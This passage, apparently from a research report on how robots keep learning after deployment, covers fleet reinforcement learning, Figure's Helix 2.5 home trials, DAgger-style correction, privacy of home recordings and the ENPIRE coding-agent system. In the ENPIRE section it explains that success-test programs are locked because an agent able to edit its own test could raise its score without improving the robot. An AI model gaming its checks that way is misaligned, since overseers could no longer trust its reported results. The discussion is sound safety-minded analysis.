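$H$ measures the spread, from 0 when all the probability lies on one value to 1 when it is even over all 201. The base is 0.6 for training on stored data and 0.9 once the fleet is working, and the program keeps the result within set limits. In the example above, $H$ is about 0.19, which gives the quantile of 0.84. With an even spread, $\tau$ would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and the estimated value would fall from 0.98 to 0.62.

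This makes the learner cautious where its estimates are uncertain. However, the spread can also be wide because some recorded actions really are much better than others, and then the rule is too cautious. The adjustable quantile helped modestly. In training on stored data alone, its average score over eight tasks was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a fixed quantile, which did better on three of the tasks. Learning a distribution mattered more. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a single number, the fleet's average score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

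### Turning the critic's scores into movements

The critic can also calculate a gradient, which shows how its score would change if each number in a chunk were slightly higher or lower. For example, it might show that a grasp one centimetre higher would score better. But sending the gradient back through all the steps of a flow-matching action head takes a lot of computation and is unstable.

LWD uses a method called Q-learning with Adjoint Matching to give each step its own target:

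1. A frozen copy of the policy, which has learned only from demonstrations, turns random numbers into a chunk.
2. The critic calculates its gradient for the finished chunk.
3. The program works backwards along the frozen copy's path and converts the gradient into a small correction for each step.
4. The action head in training learns to reproduce the frozen copy's direction plus the correction, one step at a time.

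The last stage is ordinary training towards known targets, much like imitation. The policy that it aims for is

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the frozen policy, $Q$ is the critic's score and $\lambda$ controls how much the score counts. LWD sets $\lambda$ to 2. Because the scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, a movement with the top score becomes only about 1.65 times as likely, relative to one that scores zero, as it was in the frozen policy. That is a mild preference, but it applies to each of the 240 or so chunks in a long task.

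While the fleet works, LWD also freezes the VLA's vision and language parts and updates only the action head. Liu and colleagues found that freezing them is not enough to prevent forgetting, so the old data in every training batch probably matters more.

### What four hours of practice achieved

Wang and colleagues compared LWD with imitation alone, with their own multi-task version of RECAP, and with HG-DAgger, in which people take over when a robot is about to fail and the policy learns from their corrections.

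| Method | Four long tasks | All eight tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LWD, stored data only | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD with fleet practice | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The scores for the long tasks are averages over steps, not task completion rates. Human judges gave each step 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure after several tries. If a task had six independent steps and the robot completed each 91% of the time, it would finish the whole task about 57% of the time. With a score of 0.68 per step, it would finish about 10% of the time.

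This is only an illustration, because the steps are not independent and a step that earns half a point may still have been completed. If retries and small flaws accounted for every lost point, the robot would have finished every task. The paper doesn't report how often the robot finished a whole long task, such as making a customer a cup of tea. Its headline average success rate of 95% combines sub-step scores on the long tasks with true success rates on the grocery tasks.

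The last two rows are the most informative to compare, because their learning methods are nearly the same and the main difference is the fleet's practice. Nearly all the improvement came on the long tasks, since performance on the grocery tasks was already close to the maximum. The long tasks also took about 24 seconds less on average than with imitation alone. That average counts failed attempts as the full time limit, so some of the saving may come from fewer failures.

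LWD's lead over RECAP is harder to interpret because it could come from the data, the method or the threshold for counting an action as good. RECAP collected two rounds of about 60 robot-hours, twice as much new data as LWD, but did not use LWD's store of earlier attempts and exploratory failures. It also applied one threshold to all eight tasks, whereas Amin and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task. Wang and colleagues don't state how many test attempts each score is based on, so the smaller gaps in the table are hard to judge.

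### Using failures to choose which successes to replay

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Tsinghua University, AGIBOT and Infinigence AI, October 2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, which trains a separate version of $\pi_0$ for each task and uses no critic. People first demonstrate the task and correct the robots' attempts. After that, they only label each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, and the robots learn from one another's successful movements.

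Imitating whole successes would waste much of the training on steps the robots already do well. The method therefore uses failures to find the parts of successful attempts that deserve more practice:

1. The program puts successful attempts from all the robots into a shared store. For each camera frame, a frozen copy of the policy's vision network produces a numerical description of the scene, and the program adds the positions of the robot's joints.
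2. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of it as a query. The query stops a third of a second before the recorded end, because the final frames may only show what happened after the mistake.
3. The program searches every stored success for the stretch that most resembles the query, frame by frame and in the same order. Each step forward in the query may move one or two frames forward in the success, so three seconds can match a slower stretch of up to six.
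4. It keeps the ten closest matches, with at most one from each successful attempt, and adds one second before and after each.
5. Training then selects movements from these stretches more often. The policy imitates the successful movements and never the failed ones.

Suppose a robot is closing a phone box and the lid topples over. The search finds moments when other robots held a lid at a similar angle and placed it correctly, and the shared policy trains more on those moments.

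Each stored chunk has a weight $w$ that determines how often training selects it. After a search, the program updates the weight as

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_{\text{old}} + m$$

where $m$ is the fraction of the chunk that lies inside a selected stretch. A new chunk starts at 0.5. If it lies entirely inside a match, its weight rises to 1.44, while the weight of a chunk outside every match falls to 0.44. Training then selects the first chunk 3.3 times as often. Repeated failures at the same step keep its weight high, and the weight fades once the robots stop failing there.

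The paper supports this with a simplified mathematical model. If a task consists of separate stages and stage $k$ fails with probability $\phi_k$, the benefit of training on a successful example of that stage is proportional to $\phi_k^2$. A stage that fails 20% of the time therefore gains four times as much from an example as one that fails 10% of the time. But the model assumes that learning one stage does not affect the others. In a real network all the stages share weights, so the proof does not rule out that practice with the lid makes the robot worse at another stage.

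The experiments give better support. With 16 robots, the policy's success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers removed the search and replayed successes at random, the rate was 64.2%, so imitating the fleet's successes without choosing among them made the robot worse than it had been at the start. When they kept the search but left out the extra second on each side, the rate was 57.5%.

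A three-second query can miss an earlier mistake that caused the failure. If a poor grasp near the start causes a failure two minutes later, the search returns examples of the later step, whereas LWD's critic can in principle trace the failure back to the grasp. The method also can't supply a movement that no robot in the fleet has yet made successfully.

### Results on robots outside the training fleet

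The researchers tested each policy on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 attempts on each. The table also shows how often six people succeeded when they steered a robot by remote control.

| Task | Training robots | Before fleet learning | After | Human operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
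| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

These rates cover complete tasks, and packing a phone takes ten steps, so they are stronger evidence of reliability than LWD's sub-step scores. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks because the operators' success varied widely. One packed a phone in only 5 of 20 attempts, while two others succeeded in 19.

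Fleet experience also came late in the process, after people had already made the policy fairly good. A packing policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 1.7% of tests. Human corrections raised this to 79.2%, using 978 successful attempts in which people controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded frames. The fleet's own experience then removed most of the remaining failures without further expert help.

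The paper also reports results for RL Token, Xu and colleagues' method of training small networks on top of a frozen VLA. With one robot and about 40 complete attempts, RL Token reached 85.0% on phone packing, statistically indistinguishable from the 86.7% that Collective Experience Learning reached with 16 robots. People intervened in about 40% of RL Token's practice. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether a developer has more robots or more skilled operators.

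### What a larger fleet adds

The phone-packing experiment gives the most detailed evidence on fleet size. The success rate was 50.8% with four robots, 70.8% with eight, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. The gains shrink as the fleet grows, and the last increase was four more successes in 120 tests, which could be due to chance.

On all five tasks, the policy from the smallest fleet performed worse than it had at the start. For flowers and T-shirts the difference was only two or three tests in 120, but success at phone charging fell from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots. The researchers suggest that a small fleet collects too few varied successes to match the failures it encounters. A company that piloted this method on a few robots might abandon it without learning that it works with larger fleets.

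Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data. The experiment can't separate the value of more robots from that of more attempts. Eight robots working for 12 days might do as well as 96 working for one day, or they might overfit to their own workstations.

Some evidence suggests that variety among the robots supplying data matters. Training with human corrections from a single robot cut the success rate for stool assembly on the two test robots from 63.3% to 1.7%, while corrections from four robots raised it to 80.0%. The researchers suspect that the single-robot policy had overfitted to one machine's surroundings and one operator's habits. Adding robots did not always help this kind of training, however. With 16 robots, the success rate fell back to 63.3%, possibly because the supervisors could not keep up.

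### Keeping 96 robots working

In the largest run, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a working day. Faults affected 22 robots, and a new fault interrupted part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average. Most faults started in computers or networks, and others in joints, batteries or sensors. One hardware fault lasted 72 minutes.

These faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's total working time, because the system restarted the affected robot's software while the others carried on. The researchers replayed the day's records to estimate how other designs would have performed. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, the robots would have completed 86% as many attempts. If each update had waited for the slowest robot to finish its attempt, they would have completed only 33% as many.

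The robots send camera images to cloud servers, which compute their movements. If a robot's software crashes and restarts, a movement computed for the old scene may arrive late, and the robot could move its arm as if nothing had changed. Each message therefore has an identity tag, and the restarted software discards any reply to a message sent before the restart.

The 1.3% covers only faults. The whole fleet also stopped for an hour while its operators ate lunch. Outside that break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time, and much of the remaining time went on resets. Even without expert corrections, people still had to judge about 24 attempts a minute and prepare the next ones, for example by unpacking the phone, which nobody would do for the robot in a customer's home.

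### Skills outside the training tasks

LWD starts from $\pi_{0.5}$, a model with many abilities, and Wang and colleagues describe the result as a generalist policy. They tested it only on the eight tasks it was practising. Its grocery scores stayed high while it improved at the long tasks, which shows that one policy can learn all eight together. The tests do not show whether the robot could still do other things that $\pi_{0.5}$ could do, such as folding a towel.

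AGIBOT argued in its account of SOP that training on several tasks at once keeps a model general, while training on one makes it a specialist. This is plausible for tasks in the training mixture, because replay protects them. Skills outside the mixture lack that protection, and Hu and colleagues saw such skills almost disappear after imitation training. LWD's reinforcement learning may do less damage because it stays closer to the original policy, but this would need to be measured. Collective Experience Learning avoids the problem of forgetting by giving each task its own policy, so a household robot would need a separate set of weights for every chore.

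### Sharing experience between different robots

All the robots in LWD were AGIBOT G1s, and all those in Collective Experience Learning were AGIBOT G2s. Testing on robots outside the training fleet shows that the learning transfers between individual machines of the same model. That matters because even machines of the same model may behave differently. During the 96-robot run, two robots packing phones succeeded in most of their attempts, while two others doing the same task failed in most of theirs.

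A different body is a much larger change. The G2 policy outputs 16 numbers (seven joint movements and a gripper command for each arm), which a robot with six joints per arm could not carry out. The search for similar successes also compares joint positions, so it would rarely match two robots holding the same lid with differently shaped arms.

One policy can control different kinds of robots, as the original $\pi_0$ did. Whether one kind of robot can improve from another kind's failures is still an open question, which *Learning from Fleet Experience* leaves to future work. For a manufacturer, the answer determines whether a new robot model can use what the old one learned in service.

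### When one update reaches every robot

If 16 robots shared a policy and one picked up a dangerous habit, the other 15 would pick it up too, whereas they would be unaffected if each robot learned alone. In LWD, a new version of the policy usually arrives in less than a minute and takes effect at the robot's next attempt, so the whole fleet could be running it within about six minutes. In Collective Experience Learning, the cloud servers hold the policy, so updating them changes how every robot moves.

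The system that confines a software crash to one robot doesn't similarly contain bad weights, because new weights go to every robot by design. Neither paper describes a test that a new version must pass before it controls the robots. At LWD's pace, the system would have little time for one, since a single attempt at brewing tea takes longer than sending a new policy to the fleet.

Pooled training can make robots worse even without a hardware fault or hostile data. The four-robot run trained only on successful movements, yet phone-packing success fell from 79.2% to 50.8%. If a company had sent that policy to a thousand machines, all of them would have become much worse at once.

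A developer could reduce the risk by sending each version to a few robots first and keeping the previous one ready. A large drop in the success rate would show up quickly. Ten robots that each finish an attempt every four minutes make 25 attempts in ten minutes. If their success rate had dropped from 95% to 50%, they would fail about 12 times instead of about once. A drop of two percentage points would be too small to detect in such a trial.

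Waiting for such a trial slows learning, but perhaps not by much. In the 16-robot phone-packing experiment, the success rate was 75.0% when the robots were updated every 100 training steps, 86.7% when they were updated every 500, and 80.0% when they were updated every 1,500. Since the most frequent updates gave the lowest success rate, there may be room for a check between training and release.

The check would have to cover safety as well as task success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LWD does not explicitly model safe execution, and its reward depends only on whether the task succeeds and how soon. If an update made the robots reach faster past a person's hand and finish making the tea sooner, the critic would score it as an improvement.

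## Learning from human demonstration, correction and video

A person can teach a robot to reach around somebody's hand instead of past it, which a reward for finishing the task can't do. People teach robots by steering them through a task, by taking over when something goes wrong, or by filming themselves doing the job. Video is the cheapest method because it needs no robot. In September 2026, Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reported how well its robots did household chores after learning from such video.

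### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that the robots worked "without any new training". Their program, Helix 2.5, had trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday jobs. Figure had then fine-tuned a separate copy for each chore, using data from other places.

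The robots did not learn in the test homes. For each chore, Figure used one fixed set of weights in all 30 homes, and it did not use the test results to choose them. The trials therefore tested an alternative to learning after deployment, which is to train a robot on so much human experience beforehand that it does not need to learn in each new home.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) summarises the rules from Figure's report, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so the four corners lay within about an inch of one another. To make a bed, it had to move both pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third and smooth the cover. Partial success earned no credit, and any safety intervention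 by a person counted as a failure.

Figure set aside the test toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these objects appeared in the fine-tuning data. For comparison, Figure trained a second policy with the same architecture, fine-tuning data and settings, but started it from random weights instead of pretraining it on Index. A Korean forum post, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), reproduces the counts from Figure's chart:

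| Task | Without Index | With Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but the counts work out to 8.3%. Either way, the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

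Figure designed, ran and scored these trials itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. The baseline was also weak, because Figure's second policy had no pretraining, whereas many robot policies now start from a pretrained model. The trials therefore show that pretraining on human video is far better than none, but not that it works better than the robot demonstrations used to train a model such as $\pi_{0.5}$.

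Two roboticists publicly criticised the results, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Helix 2.5 failed 183 times, which is hard to accept in a home with children and breakable objects. Nikolai Ensslen went further, saying the numbers prove that imitation learning cannot generalise, because a system that generalises works every time in a new place.

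Ensslen's standard seems too strict, and another of Figure's comparisons is evidence against it. For one of these tasks, Figure had trained its previous model, Helix 02, on data from the place where it then tested the model. Helix 2.5 matched that success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much task data. Since Helix 02 did no better in a familiar place, many of the failures probably came from the difficulty of the chore rather than the unfamiliarity of the house. The two models differ in other ways, though, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

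### What a video leaves out

A VLA learns from pairs of what the robot sensed and the command that followed. A video of someone making a bed contains the images but no commands, and it doesn't record how hard the person gripped the duvet. The person also has a different body from the robot's, with longer or shorter arms, more agile fingers and eyes at another height, so the robot might not be able to carry out the movement even with an exact record of it.

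Hand tracking supplies the missing commands. Software finds the joints of the hand in each frame and estimates its position and angle relative to the camera, $h_t$. The camera is usually on the person's head, so it moves too, and a second program works out its pose in the room, $C_t$, from the way the background shifts. Together these give the pose of the hand in the room, $H_t = C_t h_t$, and the movement between two frames is

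$$a_t = H_t^{-1} H_{t+1}$$

This movement substitutes for the robot command. If the person leans 10 centimetres to the right while holding a cup still, the cup appears to move left in the video, but the person's shift and the cup's apparent shift cancel, so the calculated movement is zero. The estimate is unreliable whenever the hand is out of view, for instance under a blanket.

The robot still needs a version of the movement that suits its own body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance controller trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, which the company had converted into positions for the robot's joints. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) adjusts the images for the difference in camera height and angle between human and robot, and maps human movements onto ones that a humanoid can physically make.

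Wearable recorders avoid some of this guesswork by measuring the movement directly. A glove can track the fingers with sensors, and a camera on the wrist keeps the hand in view. Some developers also have the person hold a robot's gripper. In the *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), Chi, Xu and colleagues had people do chores with a hand-held gripper that carried a camera, so the recordings already matched the shape and viewpoint of a robot's gripper. This is less convenient, however, and people will film themselves with a phone far more readily than they will cook dinner holding a gripper.

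### When robots start to learn from people

Physical Intelligence tried relying less on conversion. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), its researchers fitted people with a camera on the head and one on each wrist, and tracked their hands to get approximate actions. They then trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on equal parts human and robot data, using the same training objective for both, and left the network to learn how a human hand corresponds to a gripper.

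The tests covered situations that appeared only in the human recordings, such as arranging a spice rack in a new home. With three to five hours of human video per task, performance nearly doubled, and success with the spice rack rose from 32% to 71%. But performance improved only when the model had already trained on many robots, tasks and scenes. The human videos did not help when the researchers started from a model trained on images and text but not on robot actions.

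Physical Intelligence's explanation is that varied robot training teaches the network to represent a task without reference to a particular body. The company plotted the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings. Without robot pretraining, the two sets formed separate clusters, and they overlapped more as the pretraining became more diverse. Models with more overlap also performed better. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because broader pretraining could have increased the overlap and improved performance independently.

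Other groups have reported similar results, though none repeated the experiment exactly. *EgoHumanoid* found that training a humanoid on both robot and human data outperformed training on robot data alone by 51%, with the greatest advantage in unfamiliar surroundings. Walking to the right place transferred better than handling objects, which makes sense because a route across a room depends little on hand shape. Figure's *Project Go-Big* had earlier claimed that a robot learned to navigate from human video alone. *In-N-On* (2025), which appeared a month before Physical Intelligence's study, reports a policy that followed instructions found only in its human data.

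Figure's result is harder to reconcile with Physical Intelligence's. Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 from random weights on Index alone, so the model had none of the robot experience that Physical Intelligence found necessary. The amount of video may explain the difference. Physical Intelligence added a few hours per task, while Figure's *Introducing Index* says that the app behind Index receives 30 minutes of video every second. Human movements may also be easier to transfer to a humanoid with two hands than to an arm with a gripper. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

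More video does seem to help in a predictable way. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of human video with action labels, and found that its error on held-back recordings followed

$$L = a - b \log_2 D$$

where $D$ is the amount of data and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of the data therefore lowered the error by the same amount, $b$. Index takes in that many hours of raw video in about half a day.

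Figure ran a similar test with four models, each trained on twice as much of Index as the one before. It used the smaller runs to predict the error of the largest run, and the prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in error across the range. Figure says that, to its knowledge, this is the first scaling law for transfer from humans to a humanoid. *EgoScale* had reported a scaling law for dexterous hands seven months earlier.

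*EgoScale* also found that the error on held-back recordings correlated strongly with performance on a real robot. Figure has published a curve only for prediction error. For the success rate in homes, it has published just two points, with and without Index, which are not enough to estimate how much more video would raise the rate from 56% to 90%. The error also measures only how well the model predicts a demonstrator's next movement in situations that occur in the recordings, while a working robot also has to act in situations created by its own mistakes.

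### Why copying fails over long tasks

Suppose a policy picks the wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations found in its demonstrations, and a task takes $T$ steps. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar, and every action after that is wrong as well. A first mistake at step 1 then costs $T$ errors, one at step 2 costs $T-1$, and so on. Each has a probability of at most $\epsilon$, so the expected number of errors is at most

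$$\epsilon\left(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\right) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that a robot trained by plain imitation can make up to order $\epsilon T^2$ errors, where $T$ is the number of steps in the task and $\epsilon$ is the chance of a mistake at each step while the robot is still in situations like those demonstrated. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, that bound is 1,000, which allows an error at every step. Amin and colleagues' robots, at 50 commands a second, would take 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. A robot that erred at every step after its first mistake would finish those steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and would make about 370 errors on average.

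Real robots do better because they often recover from mistakes. Figure says that Helix 2.5 stepped back to reposition itself and walked around a bed to fix a bad fold, and credits Index for this behavior. That is plausible, since recordings of ordinary people handling duvets include their fumbles and recoveries. Still, small error rates add up over a long chore. If success with each of 14 toys were independent, a 40% success rate for the whole room would mean the robot succeeded with each toy about 94% of the time. On the same assumption, a 62% success rate for four towels would mean about 89% per towel.

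In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developers train a policy on demonstrations and let it run. An expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the correct action. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the policy, and repeat. After enough rounds, the policy has learned what to do when its grip is slightly off, because earlier versions gripped badly and the expert gave the correct action for those situations.

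The error rate $\epsilon$ now applies to the situations the robot really gets into, so an early mistake no longer makes all the later ones likely. The expected number of extra errors is at most of order

$$u\,\epsilon\, T$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. When the expert can put a mistake right at once, $u$ is 1, and the same numbers as before give a bound of about one error instead of 1,000. Even if the robot's own situations are harder and $\epsilon$ is ten times as large, the bound is only 10.

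DAgger helps most with mistakes that someone can still correct. If the robot drops an egg, nobody can undo it, and the rest of the recipe may be lost. In such a task $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to $\epsilon T^2$.

### Letting a person decide when to take over

DAgger is difficult for the human expert, who has to specify, for each of hundreds of moments, exactly how the arm should have moved while the robot was moving it differently. Some versions randomly switch control between the expert and the policy, which is harder still because people steer by watching the effect of their own movements. When only some of their movements take effect, they overcorrect, as a driver would if the steering wheel worked only half the time.

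Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with HG-DAgger, the method that Wang and colleagues later compared with LWD. HG stands for human-gated, because the person alone decides when to take full control and when to hand it back. Only the actions from these interventions go into the training data. The method also records how uncertain the policy was when people took over, and uses this to estimate where the policy is safe to run. Kelly and colleagues tested it on driving, in simulation and with a real car.

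Interventions like these work well in practice, as they did for AGIBOT's phone-packing robots. But DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert labels every kind of situation the policy reaches, and interventions cover only some of these.

The most obvious gap is that corrections come late. Suppose a robot starts to tilt a jug too early and the person reacts 0.8 seconds later. At 50 commands a second, the robot has sent 40 commands by then, including the one that caused the trouble, and none of them is labelled with the action the robot should have taken. The person demonstrates how to rescue a jug that is already tipping, so the robot may learn to rescue it every time without learning to wait before tilting it. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) by giving less weight in training to the robot's actions just before each takeover and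 more to the person's corrections. This discourages the mistake, but the training data still lack the action that would have avoided it.

People also differ in when they step in. A nervous supervisor takes over early and records many corrections in situations the robot would have handled, while a relaxed one waits, so the policy gets no help with its smaller errors. As the robot improves and fails less often, supervisors pay less attention and may miss the mistakes that would now be most useful to learn from. Some training methods treat whatever the person did as correct. RECAP, for example, marks every human correction as good.

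### Teaching by the owner

The supervisors in these experiments were trained operators, and even their skill varied considerably. Household robot owners have less practice, no remote-control rig and little desire to supervise a robot for hours.

Spoken corrections are easier to give. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), Shi, Hu and colleagues split the policy into two levels. The upper level uses camera images to choose a short verbal instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", and the lower level turns it into movements. When the robot makes a mistake, a person says what it should do, and the lower level follows that instruction instead. The system stores the correction with the camera images from that moment and later uses them to train the upper level to give the same instruction by itself.

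This turns an ordinary remark into a labelled example of a situation the robot reached on its own, much as DAgger requires. But the training changes only the upper level. If the lower level has never learned to hold a transparent shaker, spoken instructions won't make it do so. Remarks can also be ambiguous. "Not so hard" might refer to the robot's grip, its speed or the way it puts down the plates.

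Households also contain more than one teacher. If one partner puts clean cups in the left cupboard and the other puts them in the right equally often, a policy that learns a single average position will aim for the gap between the cupboards. A policy with a flow-matching action head can represent both choices, but each partner would still find the cups in the wrong cupboard about half the time. The developers could record who gave each example and let the robot follow the person it is working for, but the robot would have to be able to identify that person.

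When AGIBOT's stool-assembly system learned from corrections by a single robot and its operator, its performance collapsed on other machines. Most homes have just one robot, so their corrections carry the same risk. A company that pools corrections from many homes gets more variety, but it then has to separate general skills, such as holding a wet glass, from local habits, such as where one family keeps its glasses, which would be wrong in almost every other house. Learning from one home or many also relies on people giving well-intentioned corrections.

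Some companies offer to have a trained person teach the robot remotely. The robot maker 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot with an early-access price of $20,000. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated chores. Remote experts should give better demonstrations than most owners, but they also see inside the home through the robot's cameras.

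### Who sees the recordings

Teaching a robot to work in homes requires recordings of homes, which Figure collects from people who film themselves cooking, cleaning or doing laundry. They also film themselves working in restaurants, factories and offices. According to Figure's announcement of Index, the recording app has been downloaded 264,000 times in 108 countries, and contributors have uploaded over 16 million videos and received $15 million. In *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Леви reports that by September more than 86,000 people were taking part each week, using phones and wearable cameras.

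The person wearing the camera has agreed to record, but a child who walks into the kitchen, a colleague at the next desk or a guest in a café may not have agreed to be filmed. Customers can also book one of Figure's recorders to help with chores, which brings a camera into the customer's home. In its announcement, Figure says that it filters videos for quality, fraud and duplicates and that human analysts review samples from each contributor, but it does not explain how it treats faces, documents or bystanders.

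In 2022, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that intimate images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet, had appeared in private groups on social media. The testers had agreed to let iRobot collect data, but some of the contract workers abroad who labelled the images for training had posted them. More complex home robots carry the same risk, because everyone who labels a rollout or checks a correction can see inside the house.

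Remote supervision also gives an operator live access. Market Business News points out that buyers need to know when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings. A visible signal on the robot would help show when an operator is connected if the operator can't switch it off, but it would not help visitors who don't know what it means.

Companies also have a technical reason to keep recordings for a long time. Experience replay needs stored examples, so deleting videos after a month could make the robot forget what it has learned. Storing compact features instead of images, as LifelongVLA does, reduces what a thief could see at a glance, but features detailed enough to train a policy may still reveal something about the room. If an owner later withdraws consent, the company can quickly delete the original video, but it would have to retrain the policy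 without that video to be sure of removing its influence on the weights.

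## Robots that store experience without retraining

A company can erase a lesson from a file far more easily than from a robot's weights. Some developers therefore leave a large model's weights fixed and store what the robot learns separately, as text, recorded examples or program code. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen might store the note "The shaker is transparent. Look for its steel cap." The next time someone orders a cocktail, the robot's software gives the model this note along with the camera images.

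Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, call this context-space adaptation. They write the choice of an action as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $c_t$ for its context, which is everything the model receives before it acts. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change $\theta$. The alternative changes only $c_t$, and it depends on a model that can follow guidance it never saw in training.

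### Coding agents at eight robot stations

In June 2026, researchers from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, gave coding agents the job of improving a robot. A coding agent is a language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the results and revises it. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes their system of the same name, which has eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own agent.

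In the first phase, the agents use human feedback to build what a robot needs to practise unattended. They set limits on the arms' movements, and an attempt that crosses a limit counts as a failure. They write a program that puts the objects back after each attempt. They also use a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write the test that decides whether an attempt worked. For a zip tie, the test takes under 150 milliseconds to check from two camera angles that the strap passes through the head.

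These programs are then locked, because an agent that could edit its own success test could raise its score without improving the robot. Locking a bad test does not correct it, however. For the most precise tasks, the reset also puts the robot at the start of the hardest step. This saves time, but the success rate then leaves out much of the rest of the job.

The second phase runs without people. Each agent reads research papers, picks an idea, edits the control code or the training program, tries the result on its robot and studies the logs and video. The agents share their work through Git, a system for tracking changes to code. Each works on its own branch and can copy or merge changes from the others. In AGIBOT's fleets, every robot receives the same policy. Here, each station's agent chooses which changes to adopt, so a bad idea at one station need not spread to the other seven.

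More stations shortened the search. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position, the time to reach a full score fell from about five hours with one agent to two with eight. Eight robots were therefore only about 2.5 times as fast as one, and they used about 16 robot-hours instead of five. For inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. As the fleet grew, the agents spent more of their time summarising one another's work, and the cost of running the language models rose faster than the number of robots.

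Xiao and colleagues compared three kinds of agent on Push-T. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. The simulated block slides the same way every time, while friction and the robot's movements vary between real attempts. An agent that changes a line of code and sees the block land in place can't tell from one attempt whether the change helped. In later tasks, the researchers therefore encouraged the agents to combine hand-written rules with trained networks.

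### Success within eight tries

ENPIRE's headline result is a success rate of up to 99% on real tasks such as Push-T, sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. An attempt counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

With $p = 0.44$, this is $1 - 0.56^8$, or 99%, so a robot that fails more than half the time could get the same score.

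ENPIRE's robots could succeed on more or less than 44% of first tries. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tries are not independent, because the policy sees the last failure before it tries again. If the policy corrects itself well, the robots could reach 99% with a first-try success rate below 44%. If one failure makes the next more likely, for instance because a pin has jammed, the first-try rate must be above 44% to reach 99%.

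Xiao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that recovery matters in real work. They are right about pins, because a second try takes a few seconds and does no harm. But it is a poor measure for pouring tea, because the robot can't take back what it has spilled. The measure also makes comparisons with other systems difficult. The judges of AGIBOT's LWD fleet, for instance, took points off for retries.

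For pin insertion, the agents had a stricter target of 50 successes in a row. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time would get through a set of 50 trials without a failure only about once in 13 sets. But an agent that keeps testing new versions has many chances at a lucky run, so a fresh test of the final version would be better evidence.

### What ENPIRE keeps from its practice

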